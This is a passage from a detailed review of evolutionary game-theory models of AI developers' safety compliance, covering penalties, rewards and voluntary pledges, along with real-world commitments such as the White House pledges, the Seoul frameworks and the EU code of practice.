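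LaCroix and Mohseni interpret their groups of researchers as laboratories, university departments or collaborations. In their simulations, compliance increased with greater perceived danger, lower costs and agreements that needed a smaller fraction of the group. They were most surprised by how much group size mattered. A researcher's choice always decides the outcome when they work alone, but not when they belong to a very large group. If half the group must comply and complying costs 0.1, the formula above gives a minimum perceived risk of 0.27 for groups of five, 0.38 for groups of ten and 0.55 for groups of twenty.

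The formula for average payoffs in the paper's appendix mistakenly leaves out a division by each behaviour's share of the population, which would bias payoff comparisons towards the more common behaviour. The reported results don't show this distortion, but the printed proof of the group-size result relies on the faulty formula. Santos and Pacheco, whose formula is correct, also find that larger groups inhibit compliance.

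Their results include an exception when the number of compliers needed is fixed. Suppose three compliers are enough, whether the group has five members or ten. With a perceived risk of 0.9, compliance grows from a starting share of 7% in groups of ten, compared with 16% in groups of five, but it settles at 45% instead of 84%. Compliance starts more easily in larger groups, but more members can leave it to others.

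Preventing misuse could require a very high number of developers to comply, because a criminal looking for a system with weak safeguards needs only one careless supplier. If all five developers in a group must comply, a perceived risk of 0.9 sustains compliance only once 58% of the population already complies. With groups of twenty, the threshold is 89%. Above the threshold everyone ends up complying, but reaching it is much harder.

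LaCroix and Mohseni advise starting with small, voluntary agreements that ask for one thing at a time. They apply this advice to the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was then drafting for its 193 member states. They saw little reason to expect the recommendation to work much better than the 84 earlier documents, and suggested that it make modest demands at first and leave the details to individual countries. They assume that anyone who says they will comply does so, which favors voluntary agreements.

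### What people do when they know the odds

*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on how people respond to the risk of a shared loss. Each member of a six-person group received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they all risked losing it, with a probability that the researchers told them at the start.

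| Probability of loss if the group fails | Groups that reached the target | Expected earnings if nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |

If a group shares the burden equally, each player keeps €20 for certain. At a 10% risk, failing to reach the target was therefore the sensible result, and at 50%, cooperating and doing nothing paid the same on average. At 90%, cooperating paid five times as much on average as doing nothing, but half the groups still narrowly failed. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) likewise summarises the literature as showing that human groups reach the target mostly when the risk is high.

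This is good evidence that a higher shared risk makes people contribute more, although ten groups per condition is not many. It is weaker evidence for the imitation model. The players stayed in one group, watched contributions accumulate and could adjust as they went along, whereas the model has people copying others from a large population. They also knew the exact target and the exact risk. (The risk was shared, too. In the 2026 race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, raising a private setback risk had little effect.)

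### A disaster that hits the whole industry

LaCroix and Mohseni's model requires some groups to escape a disaster that hits others because, they explain, compliance spreads when people see other groups succeeding. That makes sense if each laboratory has its own scandal, but a ban on a whole class of products, or a global catastrophe, leaves no successful group to copy.

Suppose there are only five developers, all in the same group. Whatever happens, each defector earns 0.1 more than each complier, because the disaster hits them equally. Developers that copy whoever earns more will therefore stop complying, however frightened they are. This undermines the advice to form small groups. Dividing an industry into small agreements makes each member's choice matter more within its agreement, but a disaster would still hit the whole industry.

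Developers that reason strategically could do better than those that imitate one another. If exactly two of the other four comply, the fifth developer, with a perceived risk of 0.9, gains 0.8 by complying, because its compliance prevents the disaster. Three compliers and two defectors can therefore be a Nash equilibrium, though every developer would rather be one of the defectors. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. For a handful of large companies, whether fear leads to compliance depends on whether they imitate or reason strategically.

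Strategic reasoning doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a shared catastrophe doesn't stop the race because it cancels out when each competitor compares racing with waiting. This is plausible for a developer that expects its rivals to go ahead whatever it does, but much less so for one that could bring the number of compliers up to the target, because its choice then changes the chance of catastrophe.

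### Nobody knows the target

In AI, no one knows how many developers must take precautions, or how many precautions they must take, to prevent a disaster. Research on climate change suggests this uncertainty is a serious problem. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) cite earlier findings that uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be doesn't affect cooperation, but that cooperation collapses when people don't know the threshold for triggering it. In theory, groups can cooperate despite a little uncertainty about the threshold, but not a lot.

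In the five-player example, uncertainty about the target has more mixed effects. Suppose developers know only that the number needed is between one and five, with each number equally likely. Each developer's chance of being decisive is then one in five, however many others comply. With a cost of 0.1, compliance now requires a perceived risk above 0.5 instead of 0.27. But above 0.5 it spreads from any starting point, so the uncertainty removes the starting problem. In a group of ten, the chance of being decisive falls to one in ten, and at the same cost no amount of fear is enough. Uncertainty about the target therefore hinders compliance most when groups are large or the cost of precautions is high.

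Experiments partly fit this. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people into groups of five. Each person had 40 tokens and faced a 90% loss if the group fell short of its target. Groups contributed about as much towards an unknown target between 50 and 150 tokens as towards a fixed target of 100. When the average target rose to 150 tokens, three quarters of the group's total, uncertainty reduced contributions. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a warning halfway through had no effect when it cut the uncertainty by 70%, but more than doubled the chance of avoiding catastrophe when it cut the uncertainty by 90%. If AI developers behave similarly, safety research that only slightly reduces uncertainty about the danger may not change what they do.

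### Unequal fears and exaggerated ones

Developers also disagree about the danger, which can reduce compliance even if the average estimate of risk stays the same. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) notes that perceptions of risk vary both between and within countries, whereas in the basic model everyone perceives the same risk. Suppose that 40% of developers put the risk at 0.9 and 60% put it at 0.2, and that each acts on its own estimate. The less worried developers never comply. Even if all the others do, only 32% of groups of five have the three compliers needed to succeed. If everyone held the average estimate of 0.48, compliance could settle at 75% and about 90% of groups would succeed.

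Better information about the danger increases compliance only if developers are willing to comply even when the risk is fairly low. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds players who give up some of their payoff to learn the risk in each game and comply only if it exceeds their tolerance. These players raise overall compliance if their tolerance is low but reduce it if their tolerance is high, because they then accept moderate risks instead of complying.

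LaCroix and Mohseni recommend estimating the danger accurately, but add that overstating it may do less harm than understating it, since a needless precaution is usually less damaging than a disaster. Overstating the danger would be reasonable if perceived risk stayed as high as a warning made it. It does in their model, because nobody's beliefs change when a predicted disaster fails to arrive.

Real developers may stop believing the warnings. In the five-player example, exaggeration that raises the perceived risk from 0.5 to 0.9 increases compliance from 76% to 84%. If developers then discover the exaggeration and their estimate drops to 0.2, compliance falls to zero. Raising the estimate back to 0.5 wouldn't restore compliance, because it would be starting from zero and grows only once 24% of developers already comply.

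## Penalties for unsafe developers and rewards for safe ones

Losing speed might deter a developer in a short race, where losing customers hardly does. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos, *PLOS ONE*, 2021) models a race in which a safe developer can give up some of its own speed to slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one.

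In practice, a developer could slow a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate with it. It could help a safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Companies also have worse reasons for slowing each other down, and the paper mentions cyberattacks. In the model, however, only safe developers impose penalties, and only on unsafe ones, so false reports don't occur.

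Fear of misuse isn't a variable here either, but it could enter through the damage a report does. A report to a newspaper slows a rival only if customers, investors or officials care about what it contains. Greater public fear makes the same report more damaging without raising the cost to the developer that files it. This increases the ratio of damage to cost, which matters a great deal.

### When a penalty costs the punisher as much as its target

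A punisher always takes precautions. From the second round on, it reduces the speed of an unsafe rival and its own speed too. Suppose both lose the same amount, d. The unsafe developer is still the faster of the two and still wins, but it now needs

$$R=\frac{W-d}{s-d}$$

rounds to finish, so its prize is worth less per round. Applying the risk-dominance test, and ignoring sales as before, punishers have the advantage over unsafe developers when

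$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s+2W/R}$$

Take W = 100, s = 1.5 and a slowdown of 1.125. The race lasts 98.875/0.375, or about 264 rounds, instead of 67. The unsafe developer's prize drops from 150 per round to 38, and the threshold falls from 0.78 to about 0.56. Other slowdowns give:

| Speed that each loses | Rounds until the unsafe developer wins | Punishers have the advantage above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
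| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.125 | 264 | 0.56 |
| 1.4 | 986 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 or more | nobody finishes | 0.33 |

(One sentence in the paper has the condition getting easier with fewer rounds. The formula gives the opposite, and so does the paper's own advice to slow the rival as much as possible.)

At a slowdown of 1.5 or more, punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. This is unlike ordinary cooperation games, where punishment works only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher.

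It's hard to picture a company doing this, though, because at a slowdown of 1.125 the punisher's own speed is below zero. It makes no progress, sells nothing and still pays for precautions, just to delay a rival that wins anyway. The result also depends on counting payoffs per round. A developer that runs one race and counts its total winnings gets the same prize after 264 rounds as after 67, so the threshold stays at about two thirds until the penalty is strong enough to stop the race.

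### Why safety doesn't last

The threshold compares punishers with unsafe developers and leaves out safe developers that don't punish. Once everyone is safe, there is nobody to punish, so punishers and non-punishers earn the same and either can replace the other by chance. If non-punishers take over, nobody punishes the next developer that cuts corners, so the industry becomes unsafe and stays that way until punishers take over again.

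How much of the time is it unsafe? The paper's payoffs, with its values of 100 developers and β = 0.01, imply the following for a slowdown of 1.125:

| Setback risk | Time spent unsafe without punishers | Time spent unsafe with punishers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 0.70 | practically 100% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 96% | 44% |

All three risks are above the 0.56 threshold, but the penalty makes a large difference only at 0.75. A lone punisher among unsafe rivals has a negative payoff, so others rarely copy it. At a risk of 0.60, its strategy has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of spreading to the whole industry. Risk dominance means only that unsafe development is even less likely to spread from one developer through an industry of punishers.

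### Cheap penalties and over-regulation

Penalties are far more effective when they slow the punisher only a little. Suppose a punisher lowers its own speed by 0.1 and its rival's by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.9 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher wins after 111 rounds and gets a prize worth 90 per round. At a setback risk of 0.60, the industry is unsafe only about 2% of the time, whereas the penalty that slowed the punisher more had almost no effect at that risk.

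But the same penalty also reduces unsafe development where, by the paper's measure of welfare, unsafe development is better. At a setback risk of 0.10, well inside the innovation zone, two unsafe developers earn 69 each and two safe ones earn 51 each. Yet with this penalty available, the industry is unsafe only about 4% of the time. Because the punisher wins the race, developers no longer gain from cutting corners, even when doing so is almost harmless. This over-regulation also appeared in the 2021 paper's simulations, where penalties reduced unsafe development in the innovation zone when they set the punisher back little and slowed the rival a lot.

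Fear of misuse could push an industry into this range. If the public is so frightened that any report of a shortcut is devastating to the developer, developers stop taking shortcuts, even safe ones.

### Rewards work through developers that soon disappear

A rewarder is always safe and speeds up any safe developer it races against. If the help adds a gain g to the recipient's speed and takes a cost k from the rewarder's own, rewarders have the advantage over unsafe developers when

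$$p_r>1-\frac{1+g-k}{3s}$$

With a gain of 1, a cost of 0.3 and s = 1.5, the threshold is 1 − 1.7/4.5, or about 0.62. Two rewarders each move at a speed of 1.7 and finish in 59 rounds instead of 100. Unlike a penalty, a reward improves on ordinary safe development only if the gain exceeds the cost. The gain would have to exceed the cost by 2 to cover the whole dilemma zone.

Rewarders have a serious weakness: they help developers that don't help them back. A safe developer that accepts help and gives none moves at twice its normal speed, wins the whole prize and earns 201 per round, while the rewarder earns 1. When one such free-rider appears among 100 rewarders, it has about a two in three chance of replacing them all. The population then cycles from unsafe developers to rewarders, to safe developers that give no help, and back to unsafe developers.

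Rewarders are therefore rare, but they help an unsafe industry become safe. An ordinary safe developer gains almost nothing by being safe among unsafe rivals, whereas a few rewarders that meet each other do very well. At a setback risk of 0.75, adding rewarders reduces the time the industry spends unsafe from 96% to about 46%, although the population consists of rewarders less than 0.2% of the time.

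The same weakness explains why rewards don't suppress risk-taking in the innovation zone. Free-riders quickly displace rewarders, and unsafe developers then displace the free-riders. Punishers last much longer because safe developers that don't punish earn no more than punishers do.

Han and his co-authors count this return to unsafe development as a success, but it is only the second-best outcome in the example above. Two rewarders earn 86 each, while two unsafe developers earn at most 77 each, even with no risk of a setback. The developers would do best if they all kept helping each other, but they don't because free-riding earns more. A regulator might get both speed and safety by allowing only developers that contribute knowledge to use the shared knowledge.

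In the simulations, penalties worked at least as well as rewards in the dilemma zone, except when incentives were expensive but had a large effect, such as a reward that cost 1.5 and added 3. When both were available, punishers displaced rewarders because punishers accept rewards but give none, and the results resembled those for penalties alone. Developers left to themselves are therefore more likely to end up with penalties, even if rewards are the better policy.

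### More compliance can leave everyone worse off

Work on the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma gives another reason to consider more than how many players comply. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, compared players who spend some of their own payoff to punish defectors with players who spend it to reward cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward usually produced a higher total payoff. If a player spends 1 to fine another 3, their combined payoff falls by 4, whereas spending 1 to give another 3 raises it by 2.

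The results were similar for an outside institution. Rewards and fines that were equally strong and expensive produced the same amount of cooperation, but total welfare was positive only if fines took more than two units from a defector for each unit spent. When fines took three units for each unit spent, welfare was highest at a fine of about 1.6, which left around 20% of players defecting. Stronger fines increased cooperation but reduced welfare.

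An institution can also subsidise players who punish or reward others. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, simulated such policies on a grid of 10,000 players. Subsidising both punishers and rewarders produced the most cooperation, while subsidising players who cooperated but did not punish or reward had little effect. Penalising punishers nearly eliminated cooperation. These differences appeared only when the players' rewards and punishments were strong relative to their cost. When a reward or punishment cost 0.6 and changed the recipient's payoff by 1 or less, cooperation died out under every policy.

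If this carries over to AI, a government would do better to protect developers that report misconduct than to subsidise every developer that follows the rules. It should also avoid accidentally penalising developers that report misconduct, for example by treating a joint refusal to work with an unsafe company as an illegal boycott. But this result comes from cooperation games with no race and no setback risk, and *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments* shows how much a race can change the effects of punishment.

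### Choosing before the risk is known

A regulator has to choose between penalties and rewards before it knows which zone it is in. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him on new technologies: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what harm a technology does, society depends on it, so it is hard to change. Slow legislatures make this worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes generative AI as a case where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely.

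Han and his co-authors conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, because they don't suppress useful risk-taking. If a regulator can establish early that the risk is high, they favour strong penalties, and give new aircraft, medical products and biotechnology as examples.

Their measure of welfare leaves out harm to outsiders. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) subtracts what the institution spends from the players' total payoff, but it also leaves out this harm.

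A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this matters. It sets s = 1.5 and assumes that the regulator considers every setback risk from 0 to 1 equally likely. It also assumes that penalties make all developers safe whatever the risk, while rewards make them all safe above a risk of 0.62 and leave them all unsafe below it. These assumptions make both policies look better than they are, especially rewards. The table gives the average loss from each policy, compared with always having the better of safe and unsafe development. Losses are measured in units of what a safe developer earns when everyone is safe.

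| Who counts | Average loss with penalties | Average loss with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Developers only | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Outsiders too, if a setback costs them 3 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| The same, but outsiders also gain 3 times what developers earn | 0.22 | 0.72 |

Rewards are slightly better than penalties if only developers count, but penalties are better once a setback harms outsiders by more than about a tenth of what a safe developer earns. The advice from Han and his co-authors to prefer rewards under uncertainty therefore depends on harm to outsiders being very small, which is the opposite of what people who fear misuse believe.

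The calculation also depends on the regulator's beliefs about the risk. A regulator confident that the risk is below 0.1 should still avoid strong penalties, even with outside harm of 3. The table includes only harm from setbacks. Misuse of products that work as intended strengthens the case for penalties if precautions would prevent that misuse.

Timing also matters, because some mistakes are much easier to reverse than others in this model. If a regulator mistakenly suppresses unsafe development at a setback risk of 0.10 and later lifts the penalties, the first developer to cut corners among safe ones that don't punish has a 58% chance of converting the whole industry. If the regulator instead does nothing at a risk of 0.75 and later allows developers to impose the expensive penalty from the first example, a lone punisher has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of converting an industry that is already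 unsafe. Had punishers been there from the start, a lone unsafe developer would have had less than a 1 in 10 million chance of displacing them.

This is the model's equivalent of entrenchment, and it favours starting with strict rules and relaxing them later. Collingridge didn't think his dilemma was insurmountable, and recommended governance that adapts to new evidence. The model leaves out some drawbacks of starting with strict rules. Lifting a rule doesn't make up for the products that developers didn't build while it was in force, and governments don't always repeal rules that turn out to be unnecessary.

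### Whom to regulate when developers are unequal

Cimpeanu and colleagues found less unsafe development in simulated networks where a few developers have many connections. They also tested which developers a regulator should target. Their results, published in full in 2022, mostly support targeting the best-connected developers, or hubs.

In these simulations, a developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so hubs earn more than others and their neighbours tend to copy them. Being copied eventually penalises an unsafe hub. With a setback risk of 0.5, it earns about 76 per race while its neighbours are safe, but only 38 once they copy it. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it earns 51 per race. Hubs therefore tend to turn safe before the rest of the population, provided the risk is fairly high. Near the bottom of the dilemma zone, the network doesn't help and regulation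 is still necessary.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers in networks of 1,000 permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race in the dilemma zone, unsafe development fell sharply as the hubs became safe, and fell less as moderately connected developers were made safe too. Starting with the moderately connected developers didn't produce the same sharp drop. In a population without hubs, making 10% of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the others. The improvement was also greater where a developer's competitors tended to compete with one another.

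Targeting hubs did relatively little damage in a short race in the innovation zone, where most of the other developers went on taking risks, so it is attractive to a regulator that doesn't know the risk. In a long race, making only the largest hub safe usually made all 1,000 developers safe, even where they would have earned more by taking risks. That could be an advantage if outside harm is large.

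Cimpeanu and colleagues made a random 10% of the hubs permanently safe and either sped them up or funded them so heavily that others would always imitate them. Both measures added only slightly to the improvement from making the hubs safe, so which developers were safe mattered more than how much the regulator rewarded them.

The case for targeting hubs depends on large companies being more influential because they earn more in total. In simulations that divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, which might be appropriate if connections are expensive to maintain, the networks behaved almost like populations without hubs. The simulations also assume that a regulator can make a hub permanently safe, which requires a penalty large enough to deter even the richest companies.

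A different kind of model supports the same policy. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models misinformation that spreads as AI systems retrain on distorted content. It finds that when the budget is limited, focusing on the most influential platforms and accounts works better than regulating uniformly. In both models, influence spreads outward from the centre, but misuse doesn't have to spread that way, because one careless supplier, however small, is enough to make it possible.

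## Voluntary safety pledges with penalties for breaking them

Strong penalties can suppress risk-taking even when it is beneficial, and regulators rarely know in advance whether it will be. In a 2022 paper in *Technology in Society*, Han and colleagues propose voluntary commitments as a way to avoid this problem. In their model, two developers decide before they race whether to pledge to be safe. A developer that refuses can cut corners freely, because the penalty applies only to those that break a pledge.

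### Five ways to treat a pledge

An agreement takes effect only if both developers pledge. The model has five strategies, which get plainer names here than in the paper:

| Strategy | Pledges? | If the rival has pledged too | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe, and slows down a rival that cheats | Unsafe |
| Quiet pledger | Yes | Safe, but never punishes | Unsafe |
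| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open refuser | No | – | Unsafe |
| Safe refuser | No | – | Safe |

Punishers and quiet pledgers act unsafely when the other side won't pledge. This is odd because they offer safety only in exchange for safety, yet they treat a careful rival that declines to sign the same as a careless one.

A penalty lowers the pledge-breaker's speed by 1 and the punisher's by either 0.3 or 1. The other settings are those of the short race in the earlier sections, with a speed advantage of 1.5, 100 development steps and a prize of 10,000. There are 100 developers and β is 1. Pledging may also have a cost each round, but the paper gives no value for it. The numbers below are derived from the paper's payoffs and assume that pledging costs nothing unless a cost is mentioned. Han and colleagues present their own results as charts.

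### Why refusing wins at low risk and pledging wins above it

At a setback risk of 0.10, two open refusers earn 69 each and two punishers earn 51 each. An open refuser also earns 69 against a punisher, because it made no promise that it could be punished for breaking. Refusing therefore spreads. If penalties applied to every unsafe developer, the refuser would lose the race to the punisher and earn about 1.5, so the right to refuse prevents over-regulation here.

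At a risk of 0.60, in the dilemma zone, two open refusers earn 31 each, while two punishers earn 51 each. When a punisher meets a refuser, both are unsafe and earn 31. This makes it much easier for safety to take hold, because a lone punisher among refusers earns as much as they do, whereas an ordinary safe developer earns almost nothing among unsafe rivals. Once there are two punishers, they earn more when they meet each other. A lone punisher has about a one in four chance of converting the whole industry.

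This works so well because a punisher and an open refuser earn the same when they meet. The risk-dominance test therefore depends only on what each earns against its own kind, and punishers have the advantage whenever two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. That is true above the collective threshold of 0.33, so there is no dilemma zone between these two strategies.

If pledging lowers a developer's payoff by 1 per round, as much as the precautions do, whether or not the rival agrees, the lone punisher's chance drops from one in four to about one in 100, which is no better than luck.

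At higher risks, Han and colleagues report that safe refusers take over. This seems inconsistent with the rules they describe, since pledgers cut corners against safe refusers and beat them in every race. Unless pledging is very expensive, punishers and quiet pledgers should win together at those risks. They report this pattern in the appendix for a variant with different rules, so the two sets of results may have been switched, though developers end up acting safely in both.

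### How cheats get in

When penalizing a cheat slows the punisher by 0.3, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5, so the punisher wins. When it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops completely and the cheat wins. In that case, at a risk of 0.60, the cheat earns about 22 per round and the punisher loses 1.

A single cheat still can't displace punishers, because they earn 51 with one another. But quiet pledgers can replace punishers by chance, like the non-punishers in the previous section, and cheats can then spread because a cheat among quiet pledgers earns 61 to their 51. Once everyone cheats, each developer earns 31. A punisher with the cheap penalty earns 72 against cheats and soon replaces them, but one with the expensive penalty can't replace them.

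| Setback risk | Cost of penalty to the punisher | Time unsafe if every unsafe developer faces penalties | Time unsafe if only broken pledges do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 1 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.3 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.60 | 1 | practically 100% | 67% |

Pledges restore risk-taking where developers gain from it when penalties take little to impose, and they make part of the dilemma zone safer when penalties take a lot to impose. At a risk of 0.60, penalties that take little to impose work well on their own, and adding pledges doesn't improve on them.

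Nearly all of the 67% of the time that the industry is unsafe is spent under broken pledges. A small cost of pledging, 0.1 per round, reduces the unsafe share to about 20%. Cheats pay this cost and developers who openly refuse to pledge do not, so refusers replace cheats, and punishers can then convert the refusers. A modest joining fee would therefore help, but a fee as high as the cost of precautions would deter everyone from pledging.

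If there is no penalty and the risk is 0.60, the industry spends about 96% of its time with every developer pledged but cheating.

### Leaving punishment to an institution

Han and colleagues also model a version without punishers, in which an outside body, such as the European Union or the United Nations, slows cheats down. An ordinary pledger keeps its full speed and beats a cheat moving at 0.5. This removes the weakness that let cheats in, because enforcement no longer depends on pledgers' willingness to punish. If the institution also slows both parties when two cheats have pledged to each other, an industry of cheats becomes less profitable than one of open refusers, which soon replaces it.

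The results otherwise resemble those for peer punishment, with more safety in the dilemma zone and no loss of risk-taking below it. A weaker penalty of 0.5 protects less of the dilemma zone because it only slows the cheat to the pledger's speed. If this penalty starts in the second round, the cheat keeps its half-step lead and still wins the prize.

In this model, the institution uses no resources, catches every breach and never punishes an innocent developer, whereas peer punishment sets back the developer that carries it out. The comparison therefore favors institutions. Without these assumptions, institutions would still have their real advantage, which is that no competitor has to sacrifice its own position to enforce the rules.

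### Pledges follow the developers' interests

A voluntary scheme leaves a gap for people who fear misuse, because developers pledge only when safety benefits them as a group. Suppose each setback also harms outsiders by three times what a safe developer earns. Safety is then better for society at any risk above 0.11, as calculated in an earlier section, but pledging still spreads only above 0.33. At a risk of 0.20, everyone openly refuses to pledge, so the institution has nothing to enforce.

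At that risk, refusing to sign would have to lower a developer's payoff by more than 5.3 per round before punishers had the advantage. Even if public fear led to a complete boycott of refusers, their losses would again fall well short of this, so fear of misuse would have to put the prize at risk, for example by keeping non-signatories out of government contracts or whole countries.

### What companies did with their pledges

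The largest test so far concerns eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 83% of the indicators, Apple met 13%, and the average was a little over half.

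Companies scored much lower on some commitments than on others. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. This is one of the commitments that matter most for misuse. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored above zero on sharing information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-generated images and sound, but half of the companies don't make models that produce either, and most of those got full marks because the commitment didn't apply to them.

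These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company might guard its model weights very well and say nothing about it, partly for security reasons. This weakens the study as evidence of cheating, but it also undermines the model's assumption that a rival or regulator can see a breach. If quiet compliance and broken promises look the same in 16 companies' public records, an enforcer relying on those records would punish some honest companies and miss some cheats. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

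At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework defining the risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep those risks below set thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had still not published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, names six companies with no published framework, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower.

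Missing a deadline to publish a document is about the easiest breach to detect, since anyone can check whether the document exists. Two in five signatories still missed the deadline, and the commitments carried no penalty for doing so.

It's harder to say whether the other twelve are keeping their word. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The low scores partly reflect how new the field is, and a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would reach 54%. But the commitments are often worded too loosely for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" even about pausing development.

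Companies can also rewrite their pledges, which no strategy in the model can do. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and 2026. Revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and a new version can be stricter than the old one, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers worry could lower standards across the industry. In the pledge model, pledging spreads because punishers turn unsafe when a rival won't commit. They return to safety as soon as the rival signs, but a company that has loosened its policy because of a competitor may not.

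Outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain rare, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standardised external audits. California's SB-53 penalises large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The model's pledges are also between pairs of companies, whereas real ones cover a whole industry. If signatories insist that everybody joins, an agreement becomes harder to reach as the number of companies grows. If each company independently signs with a probability of 90%, two companies reach an agreement 81% of the time, five companies 59% and twenty companies 12%. An agreement that allows a few companies to refuse is easier to reach, but its members must then race against companies that made no pledge.

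### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a pledge with penalties. Companies choose whether to sign, but signatories whose models pose systemic risks must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. They can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI had signed. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

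Most large Western developers joined and Meta openly refused, as supporters of voluntary pledges would hope, but this is poor evidence for the model. Han and colleagues give open refusers a freedom that they don't have in Europe, where the AI Act still applies and a company that hasn't signed must show compliance in some other way. Signing is therefore mainly a choice about how to obey the law. Applying the law to refusers addresses the risks to outsiders that go unchecked in the model, but it also brings back the possibility of over-regulation that the pledges were meant to avoid.

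### The proposal to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, and observed that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We must pace the frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

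Governments were less united. White describes mixed reactions from policymakers in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, and China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Some critics also suspect government intervention would mostly protect the companies already in the lead.

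An endorsement becomes a pledge in Han and colleagues' sense only when somebody defines a breach and attaches a penalty. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published twelve days after the essay, models whether companies could slow down without a penalty. It assumes two firms that plan ahead and respond to each other continuously, with no imitation and no regulator.

Each firm can advance its capability at any speed from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or rises as the firm's lead over safety research grows. Unless and until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate β for each unit of its rival's, with α larger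 than β.

Suppose both firms have just reached the safety threshold. If they race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and they accept a risk of disaster λ. (Since the risk can rise during a race, λ is the constant risk that would make racing worth the same.) Pacing together is at least as good as racing together if

$$\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up (1 − g)α and gets nothing in return from the rival. It therefore slows down only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

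For an invented example, suppose that a year of racing adds 20% to a firm's profits, a rival's year of racing takes off 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed:

| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

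In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but each races if it expects the other to. Public statements might help here even without penalties, because they can change what rivals expect. Below 5%, statements without penalties don't change what firms do.

### When the leader pauses and the follower races

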